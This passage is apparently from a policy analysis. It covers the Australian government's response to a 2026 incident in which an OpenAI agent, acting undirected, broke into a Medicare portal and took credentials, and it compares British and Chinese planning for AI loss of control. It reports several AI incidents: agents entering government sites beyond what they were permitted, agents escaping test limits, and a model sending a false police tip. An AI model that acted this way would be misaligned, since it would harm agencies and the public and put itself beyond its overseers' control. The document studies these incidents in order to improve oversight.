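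Two sources show how news of the breach travelled through the government. One is the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from an inquiry led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). The other is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the minister responsible for Services Australia tabled in parliament on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct a timeline.

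### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

| Date in Australia | What happened | What the step could establish | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19, between 4 and 5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal | | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach while reviewing old training and test runs | Whether its models had misbehaved | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public | That the portal might have a flaw | 83 |
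| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Cyber security staff find the email in a daily sweep | Whether the report deserved attention | 84 |
| September 14 | Staff begin validation | Whether the flaw was real | 87 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw and report to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | Whether an outsider could use it | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | Who else needed to act | 92 |

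OpenAI told the government about the breach 83 days after it happened. It seems not to have known for the first 54 days, but it knew for the other 29 and did not report it. The government then took nine days to inform its own senior officials, about a tenth of the total delay.

Those nine days had several causes. The email lay unread for 35 and a half hours. A team that checks an inbox every day should have found it on the Thursday it arrived, so that day's check either missed it or didn't happen. A weekend followed, and Services Australia reported the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on Tuesday, September 15, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency. The news took another four days to reach the National Cyber Security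 Coordinator, who leads the response to major cyber incidents.

### The questions staff asked

Tip-offs typically come from researchers who have noticed a weakness in a website and want the owner to fix it. Some of these reports are wrong, so the team first checks whether the flaw exists. On Monday staff began an "initial validation", and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives a "heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". His team was already strengthening the system's defences, and analysts worked on the problem overnight. By Tuesday they had their answer, with help from penetration testers, who attack the agency's own systems to find weaknesses.

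This was competent work, but it could not have shown why the model had broken in, whether OpenAI had stopped it, or where else it had been. Before the agent turned to Medicare, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI did not warn the Institute until September 24. OpenAI's models had also taken data from Victoria's health department, which the company told on September 10, and from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, which it told on September 18. If Services Australia had rung OpenAI on September 11 and asked for a list of the other agencies involved, the Institute might have had its warning nearly two weeks earlier.

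OpenAI had helped to put the event in the wrong category. Its security team wrote to an address for reporting flaws and described a "security vulnerability", although it also said in the email that an OpenAI model had found and used the flaw. The team added that the company had found no evidence that the model had reached any credentials. By the end of September, however, Stanciuc reported that the agent had taken login credentials. Anyone who judged the severity of the breach from the email alone would have underestimated it.

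### Whether it was new

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on October 6 that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). It was novel because no person had chosen the target. Officials could read that a model had carried out the breach, but the Rapid Review found that they were unsure how novel the incident was, if at all, and so did not consider its wider implications for policy and regulation early on.

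Some of the evidence they needed was public. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On August 26, fifteen days before the email to Services Australia, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported on OpenAI's own study of that breach and the warning signs the company had missed. A cyber security team at a benefits agency can't be expected to follow such reports closely. Following them is much nearer to the job of Australia's AI Safety Institute, which was best placed to say whether the incident was new. But the Institute was among the last to learn of the Medicare breach, hearing about it only when the Prime Minister's office did.

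Once senior officials knew of the breach, they quickly recognised it as autonomous action by an AI. On September 24, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York, and the government published PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the Rapid Review. The *Terms of Reference* attributed the incident to "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model. "Misaligned" is the AI industry's word for behaviour that a system's developers or users did not intend. The document identified autonomous action, without using that term, at most two weeks after the email.

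### The Rapid Review's finding

The Rapid Review concluded that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity, but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Similarly, the American hijacking protocol of 2001 had not suited hijackers who meant to crash. The Australian government acknowledged the problem in writing within about two months of learning of the breach, whereas historians had to infer most of the effects of routine in 1940 or 1962 from orders and memoirs.

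The finding still needs some care, because Services Australia, ASD and the National Cyber Security Coordinator all took part in the review of their own response. Concluding that the procedures were built for something else is more comfortable for them than concluding that people were slow. Taken literally, the finding is also true of any procedure, because nobody can design a routine for an event that nobody has thought of. PM&C more usefully recommended better information sharing between the technical agencies, other agencies that support them, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so that decision-makers hear early about incidents "with significant public interest implications". This addresses the four days after September 15, when only part of the national cyber system knew about the breach.

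The ordinary procedures may not have been as good as the Rapid Review suggests. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined how Services Australia managed cyber security incidents. It found the arrangements only "partly effective" and judged the agency poorly placed to keep its services running or restore them after a major breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The ANAO's audit summary shows that Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations, and the agency had two years to improve. But an unread email and a quiet weekend look more like ordinary weaknesses than the result of procedures designed for the wrong threat.

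### Crisis leadership by hazard

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework sets out in advance which part of government leads the response to each type of hazard. The National Emergency Management Agency coordinates help after floods and bushfires, the health department leads in a pandemic, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator leads in a major cyber incident. Officials therefore don't have to argue in the first hours about who leads, unlike the CIA and the US Air Force, which argued about who should fly over Cuba.

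AI poses a difficulty because most hazards are effects, such as a power cut or a shortage of medicine, while an AI agent is a possible cause of many of them. In the invented case of the medicine wholesaler, the health department would handle the insulin shortage and the cyber coordinator would handle the intrusion, but no one would be obviously responsible for the agent itself. Human attackers can also cause many kinds of hazard, but police and intelligence agencies exist to look for them.

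The Rapid Review identified part of this problem. It predicts that AI will change the likelihood, severity and consequences of many hazards, "not just cyber security", and calls for the agencies that lead on them to reassess their plans. They are due to report their findings and any proposed changes by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Leaving the reassessment to these agencies is sensible up to a point, because the health department, for example, knows far more about the supply of medicines than any AI office could. But the same approach led British planners to leave Covid-19 in a gap between two categories, each of which seemed complete to the people who maintained it.

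The June incidents were a small example of how agencies can miss a problem that is spread across them. OpenAI's models had approached two federal bodies and two state ones, which deal with health, welfare payments and crime statistics. Each body had a minor problem with its own website, and only OpenAI could see that the problems were related. By October the company had confirmed access to data on at least five Australian government websites and had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide about similar incidents. Someone in government has to keep a list of these incidents, whatever type of hazard each is classed as. The AI Safety Institute is a plausible candidate, and one recommendation is that it consider what capacity it needs for research and for testing models.

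### The meaning of "AI-driven cyber incident"

PM&C used the phrase "AI-driven cyber incident" in the titles of both its documents. The terms of reference describe the event more exactly, as misaligned activity "resulting in a cyber incident". The titles mention the incident but not the misaligned activity that caused it. "AI-driven" is also ambiguous, since it could describe either a criminal using AI to attack a hospital or an agent that nobody directed. The American definition of a control incident distinguishes these cases by who or what gave the instruction.

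The label affected who took part and what they studied. PM&C named four other participants: two cyber security authorities, the AI Safety Institute and the agency whose website the agent had entered. The topics included rules for reporting AI-driven cyber incidents, vulnerabilities that AI discovers, and "cyber-related AI safety incidents". An agent that made an unauthorised payment through a normal account, or gave false information to the police, would have been at the edge of these terms or outside them.

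The government's first practical step also suited the label. By September 29 it had ordered departments to urgently review the cyber security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The government already knew how to take this step, and it was useful against human intruders as well as agents because old systems are easier for anyone to enter.

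Even so, the Rapid Review's conclusions went beyond the label. Its third recommendation is that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". OpenAI stayed closer to the old vocabulary, apologising in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for "a new kind of cyber incident".

Older habits are more visible in the advice Australian security agencies give to others. In a 2026 advisory, the Department of Home Affairs told government bodies to respond to faster AI-assisted attacks by fixing long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* interprets the advisory as treating AI as something that worsens existing weaknesses rather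 than as a wholly new kind of risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* tells organizations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from malicious people using AI and from the organization's own use of it. The agent that entered the Medicare portal fits neither category, because it belonged to another organization and nobody was using it maliciously.

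In late October, a month after the breach became public, ASD warned that AI was an "unprecedented" threat. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reported that the warning was about hackers and foreign governments that use AI to find weaknesses faster and attack on a larger scale. ASD had issued more than 4,400 warnings in the past year, 80 per cent more than the year before, and it linked attackers to China, Russia and North Korea. This emphasis may well be right, since the known harm from agents acting on their own in Australia is tiny by comparison and watching foreign hackers is ASD's job. But a reader of these three documents would not learn that a well-meaning company's agent might break in.

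### Other explanations for the delay

Lack of information explains most of the 92 days, because Services Australia did not know about the breach for 83 of them. Kwon agreed with the committee that the agency might never have discovered it without the email. The agency's security operations centre works around the clock but did not notice the agent in June. Coker quoted a security researcher who thought the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government had taken to detect the intrusion. The agency's monitoring may have had a weakness that a human intruder could have used just as well.

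OpenAI also wrote to a general mailbox, which Albanese criticised. A telephone call to the Australian Cyber Security Centre would have saved at least the first day and a half. It might have saved more, because the centre could have contacted the coordinator without waiting for Services Australia to finish its tests. But the centre had the report from September 15 onward, so the choice of mailbox can't explain the four days that followed.

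Albanese also described the privacy harm as minor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The portal publishes health statistics, and investigators found no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal details. On the American cyber severity scale, such a breach would probably be a Level 1, or a Level 2 at most. A prime minister's office could not function if it heard about every incident of that size within a day. This is a good reason for the staff to have treated the report calmly, but it rests only on the size of the harm. Albanese added that the matter was serious because similar behaviour elsewhere might have worse effects.

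Staff also had a real flaw to fix, and they were right to start with it, because it was dangerous no matter who had last used it. But they could have fixed it and told others at the same time, and to some extent they did. McDonald alerted his fellow technology executives on September 14, before the tests were complete. The warning went up the agency's technical hierarchy as soon as staff had something to report, but it took longer to reach people outside that hierarchy who might have interpreted it differently.

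Leaders' choices don't explain any of the nine days, because the leaders didn't know about the breach. There is also little sign of self-interest. The agency reported the breach to the cyber centre on the day it confirmed the flaw, which it is unlikely to have done if it wanted to hide an embarrassment. Concern about publicity came afterwards, when government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready.

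If the same email had come from a researcher who admitted to entering the portal and reading some files, the team would have found it in the same sweep, waited through the same weekend and run the same tests. The Prime Minister's office would probably never have heard about it. The routine therefore led staff to treat the agent as they would have treated a person, at the same speed and without asking the questions that only an agent raises. The omission did very little harm in this case because the run had ended in June. Nine days would have been a long delay if the agent had still been active or if many customers had been using it.

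Kwon said OpenAI had waited to speak to those affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". Services Australia also established the facts before it told anyone outside the agency. Checking first is normally a good rule for a vulnerability report, because a false alarm wastes other people's time. Kwon said OpenAI had learned to send partial information earlier, and to more than one part of a government.

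### New duties for AI companies

The government published the Rapid Review's 18 recommendations on November 10 and accepted all of them. Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties, and the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. It is considering six obligations for AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents, independent evaluation of models, and security controls at every stage of development. None of this was law by early December. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider" a duty to report, and it sets no deadline.

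A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the Medicare delay. If OpenAI had faced a limit of 15 days from discovery, like the one California sets for the most serious incidents, it would have had to report by August 27, 69 days after the breach instead of 83. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to discover the breach. Better monitoring would have saved more time, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In October, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

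The Rapid Review also proposes to protect companies that report early, with safeguards "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Those protections restrict what Australian authorities may do with information a company gives them about a cyber incident. This existing cyber procedure offers a kind of protection that the American guidance of October 2026 lacked.

Another recommendation, by contrast, is that officials consider a new offence of failure to prevent harm. It would apply to a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" if the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Computer crime laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them hard to apply to an agent that nobody instructed. The proposed offence would depend instead on what the company had done beforehand. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, said that no one should be able to argue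 that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, supported criminal liability because he thought AI companies were too rich for fines to matter.

Both proposals are reasonable, but they conflict unless Parliament decides how far the protection extends, because a prosecutor could use an honest report against the company that wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee on October 6 that they would welcome compulsory reporting, a month before the government raised the idea of a criminal offence. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the Medicare breach.

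### A false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police using a website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that the tip had been marked as spam. By then, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

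A police tip line has to separate useful information from rubbish, and here it did, because no detective spent a day on an invented lead. But once the tip was labelled as rubbish, interest in who had sent it ended. The Medicare case was similar, in that the flaw was assessed correctly but nobody asked about the agent. The Philadelphia case is weaker evidence about routines, though. The email to Services Australia named OpenAI's model, whereas a false tip from a model looks much like one from a person, so even police with a perfect procedure for AI incidents would probably have discarded it.

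## AI loss of control in British and Chinese emergency planning

Australian officials had to classify an AI agent's break-in after it happened, whereas British and Chinese officials had named a more serious danger, loss of control, before any comparable incident became public. Britain and China then gave much of the practical work to specialist computer security bodies, as the United States did.

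British officials have used the term "loss of control" without settling what it means. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the technology department how it defined the term and whether other departments shared the definition. The minister's written reply (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) described research on the subject but gave no definition. In October the government called it a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". An agent that evaded its monitors for an hour would fit that description, even if its operator could then switch it off.

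### AI in the National Risk Register

Britain's main public list of possible emergencies is the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on July 14. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials score acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods and terrorist attacks, from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. They use a separate method to assess chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. They class AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

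Classifying AI as a chronic risk suits some of its effects, such as gradually increasing dependence on it. But an AI agent suddenly disabling a power grid would be an acute event. Officials must explain how chronic risks make each acute risk worse, and the guide's example for AI is that it makes cyberattacks faster, more efficient and easier to launch. The guide's account of what changed in 2026 includes no scenario in which an AI system acts on its own.

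The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) reports seven new risks, including cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Officials connected these attacks with the rapid spread of AI. In the water scenario that Muncaster (2026) describes in *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, a malicious actor gets into the systems that run a water company and installs destructive malware. Officials put the likelihood of this at 5 to 25 per cent and the death toll at up to 200.

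The new entry on interference in democratic processes is broader. It covers attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of hacked information, and "deterioration of the online information space". The last can happen without a human culprit, so it could include AI agents that flood an election campaign with false stories without being told to. But the Cabinet Office's announcement linked the entry to company and overseas donations and did not mention AI in connection with it.

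The table shows where some invented events might fit, if nobody had told the agent to act.

| Event | Closest entry | Cause the entry assumes |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shuts down a water company's control systems | Cyberattack on water infrastructure | A malicious actor |
| An agent installs a faulty update that crashes computers across the country | Digital resilience failure | A technical failure, like the global IT outage of July 2024 |
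| Agents fill social media with false election news | Interference in democratic processes | Mostly people with political aims |
| An agent copies itself to rented servers and keeps running | No obvious entry | |

An event's likelihood score can also depend on whether officials class it as malicious. They estimate the chance of a malicious event over two years, because malicious threats can change quickly, and the chance of any other event over five. If an agent has a constant 2 per cent chance each year of causing a particular disruption, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.98^2, or about 4 per cent, which scores 3 for likelihood. Over five years it is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent, which scores 4. An agent that acts unprompted isn't malicious, so officials would presumably use five years, even though AI can change as quickly as malicious threats.

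### Why the register has no such scenario

The 2025 edition also treated AI as a chronic risk. The UK government's accompanying *Chronic Risks Analysis* discussed AI in a chapter called "Technology and cyber security", after sections on cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of large technology companies.

Officials had considered loss of control. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next National Risk Register would include it. Jarvis did not promise that it would, but said the technology department kept a separate AI Risk Register, which already contained loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The National Risk Register also leaves out some highly sensitive subjects, so the classified assessment behind it may contain more.

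There are reasonable grounds for the omission. Most of the known agent incidents became public after July 14. The House of Lords Library notes that experts have identified ways loss of control might happen, but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain. The register does include a pandemic caused by an unknown "disease X", with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent, but officials can base that figure partly on past pandemics. They have no past cases of loss of control in the strict sense to draw on.

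They could still have written a smaller scenario, such as an agent that disrupts medicine orders across a region. Local emergency planners, businesses and charities use the National Risk Register, and without such a scenario they have little reason to ask who can stop an agent. The guide partly answers this objection by telling planners to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A hospital without water needs tankers whether a hacker or an agent stopped the pumps. Preparing this way works less well if the agent is still running, because it may shut the pumps down again.

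### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. If names and categories narrow what people study, the change should have led researchers to study hackers and criminals more and the behaviour of AI systems less.

Most of the evidence suggests the opposite. In a letter about the AI Security Institute that year, Kyle, then the technology secretary, warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. The Institute lists "risks from autonomous systems" in its remit, alongside cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and criminal misuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it measures autonomy by testing models on early skills that dangerous abilities depend on, simplified versions of AI research, and simplified tasks in which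 a model has to copy itself from one computer to another.

The Institute also studies whether models tend to act against their users' intentions, according to Narayan. It supports the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research on making AI systems follow the goals people give them. The intelligence services were also concerned about autonomous systems. In a House of Lords debate, a peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

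The Institute kept working on autonomous behaviour after its name changed. But being able to measure whether a model can copy itself does not necessarily equip the Institute to help a hospital when one does. Its results will matter in an emergency only if the people who write emergency plans use them. The US civil defence agency paid for years of research on fire, but the officers who chose nuclear targets did not use it.

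### The October announcement

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits. On September 4, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan, by then minister for AI, which reporting rules covered such incidents (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) set out the government's plans on October 12. Much of the announcement concerned defence against attackers. Two pilot projects had used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and ministers wanted to extend them. Narayan said he aimed to make Britain an exceptionally hard target for anyone attacking it with AI.

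The announcement also covered risks from AI that nobody is using to carry out an attack. The government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber defence, and the AI Security Institute were to work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Officials would also look at how to identify and report near-misses. Narayan told AI companies to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control.

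British officials wrote that existing procedures might not be enough because a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread further than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise. Australian officials reached a similar conclusion only after the Medicare breach. The British case counts against Allison's expectation that organizations make large changes only after undeniable failure, although the government has so far announced a change but not made it.

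### Who would have to report

The Bill may be an awkward way to address loss of control because of the organizations it regulates. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Bill tightens cyber security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organizations' computers. It also requires organizations to report serious attacks within 24 hours and increases fines. These duties fall mainly on potential victims, but the company that can switch off a misbehaving agent may be an AI developer.

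In the Medicare case, for example, such a duty would have been useless until OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach. If the duty had applied to OpenAI, the Australian government could have learned of it four weeks earlier. A near-miss is even harder for a potential victim to report, because a hospital may never notice an agent that tries to get in and fails.

The government has not settled the details, so it could still extend the duties to developers. But the only amendment the Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 was a promise to review whether the Bill's rules should cover government services. The office described the Bill as protection against attacks and did not mention loss of control in that passage.

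### The Institute's warning to the Prime Minister

The AI Security Institute's directors gave Prime Minister Andy Burnham a much broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter is dated November 29, and the government published it the next day. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the Institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (ABC News, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The Institute also thought current safety methods had "significant limitations". It found no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

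Burnham was especially concerned about AI systems that build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. A cyber security centre could do little about this on its own, because nobody would be breaking into anything. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he hopes governments will sign in November 2027.

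Burnham's immediate orders to departments were about cyberattacks instead. An attack had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and he said AI tools had helped the attackers. He ordered an investigation and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The government also planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on December 9.

Routine could explain why the orders concerned cyber defence, but so could sensible priorities. The attack had already forced the government to take some services offline, while the Institute was warning about what might happen later. Departments also know how to review their computer security, but none could carry out an order to keep control of AI worldwide.

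The NCSC's habits of presentation showed in November, when it warned in *Cyber chief* that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and that cheap technology had left organizations exposed. Such attacks are within the centre's remit, but it is now also half of the team planning for AI agents that act without anyone directing them to attack. The latest budget provides another £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. How the money is divided among these uses would show more about priorities than the total does.

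### China's framework

In China, cybersecurity bodies were among the first to name loss of control as a risk. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes it as non-binding guidance that sorts risks into those inherent in AI, those from its applications, and those that affect society. The framework lists both loss of human control and the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. It also grades risks by the setting and scale of an AI system's use and by the system's level of intelligence.

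In September 2025 the two bodies added "prevent loss of control" to the framework's principles and called for more agreement on a joint response to the risk. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that cyber specialists see only hackers. Language may have made the step easier, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese committee did not have to choose between the two words, each of which the British institute has used in its name.

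### China's emergency plan and response guidelines

In February 2025 the Chinese government released a new National Emergency Response Plan. It placed "artificial intelligence security" on a list of areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", along with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

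Zhang and colleagues infer from the plan that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. They may be right, but a place on a list is weak evidence, because "artificial intelligence security" could also cover a data leak or a wave of fake videos. The list does support the more modest conclusion that its drafters thought of AI as more than a branch of data security, since they listed the two separately.

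A more practical document followed in September 2025, when TC260 issued emergency response guidelines for companies that provide generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Zhang and colleagues call the guidelines the country's first attempt at a structured playbook for such incidents. The guidelines divide a company's work into the four stages of China's Emergency Response Law:

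1. Prevention and preparedness.
2. Monitoring and early warning.
3. Response and rescue.
4. Recovery and reconstruction.

The guidelines also set four levels of severity and ten categories of incident. TC260 took the categories from a national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. The guidelines cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks, backdoors and tampering with models, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

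Such monitoring would probably catch a chatbot that gives instructions for a crime. It might miss the medicine wholesaler's agent, because the command to log in to an ordering portal looks ordinary unless the monitoring system has data showing that the agent had no permission to change the orders.

China's regulation of public AI services is another precedent, alongside cyber defence. Since 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion have had to register them and pass a security assessment, which includes showing that a model upholds "core socialist values". A standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Chinese companies therefore have much more practice in checking the content their models produce than in stopping an agent's actions.

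Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. This conclusion supports their own proposal that the government require developers to decide in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which safeguards, but it also fits the contents of the rules. More specific thresholds for loss of control appear in a voluntary July 2025 framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research body, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework sets "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead a developer to stop work on a model or withhold it.

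### Concern and procedure

| | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where officials name loss of control | The AI Risk Register and the October 2026 announcement | The AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Legal force | None yet; ministers are exploring changes to a cyber security bill | None; the framework is guidance |
| Main bodies doing the work | NCSC and the AI Security Institute | TC260 and CNCERT |
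| Procedure for responders | In preparation | Guidelines for generative AI companies, based on cyber incident categories |

China has gone further than Britain in writing a procedure, but the British government has described the problem with AI agents more precisely. Neither the procedure nor the description shows that a team could stop an agent in practice. After Exercise Alice in 2016, British health officials had a good list of 12 actions on coronaviruses, but nobody was assigned to carry them out.

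Albiston Shadow, the largest British home defence exercise in decades, will take place in 2027. It will test the response to hybrid attacks, in which a hostile state combines methods such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation. The scenario is secret and might include an AI agent, but because the exercise is about attacks, players will know from the start that there is an enemy. Officials could spend several days practising for an AI-assisted attack without having to work out whether anyone had sent the agent.

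### Will cyber categories narrow the work?

Cyber bodies may be able to build a response fastest. They already receive incident reports, know the operators of essential services and employ people who can trace activity through a network. A new agency would have to develop these contacts and skills from scratch. Neither AI agents nor human intruders can now exploit the weaknesses that the British pilots fixed. TC260 and CNCERT have also shown that cyber specialists can include loss of control among the risks they list.

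Officials may narrow the category of loss of control as they turn a general concern into working documents, and there are signs of this in both countries. China's framework includes loss of control, but the response guidelines sort incidents by an older cyber standard. British ministers talk about humans losing control of AI, but the public register treats AI mainly as an aid to attackers, and the Bill was designed for attacks on essential services. After Exercise Cygnus, officials similarly left what ministers had asked for out of their work plan.

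On present evidence, cyber bodies are a sensible place to start. The risk that they will view the problem too narrowly is real but not yet proven. Britain has reduced that risk by pairing the NCSC with the AI Security Institute, whose staff study why models behave as they do. The arrangement will work only if the Institute helps design the procedure and is not just called in after the cyber team has classified an incident.

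The finished British plan will provide the first useful evidence. It should show clearly whether the reporting form covers who instructed the agent, whether the agent is still running and who can stop it, and whether developers have to fill the form in. A year of near-miss reports would provide more evidence, which researchers could compare with the incidents that AI companies disclose themselves. If the companies' lists included unauthorised payments and false police tips but the government's list contained only break-ins, the cyber categories would be excluding part of the problem.

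An exercise could test this more directly. Two similar teams would respond to the same failure at a water company. A human intruder would cause the failure for one team, and another company's AI agent, acting without being told to, would cause it for the other. Observers would record how long each team took to restore the water, and whether the team facing the agent contacted the agent's operator and asked about other copies.

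The designers should also vary the severity, using the degrees of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. A "deviation" causes harm below the level of a national emergency, and a good cyber team might handle it without special training. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. If cyber teams did well at both levels, or improved quickly with practice, there would be little reason to move the work elsewhere. If they kept restoring the water supply but overlooking the AI agent, the government would need to change the procedure or put different people in charge.
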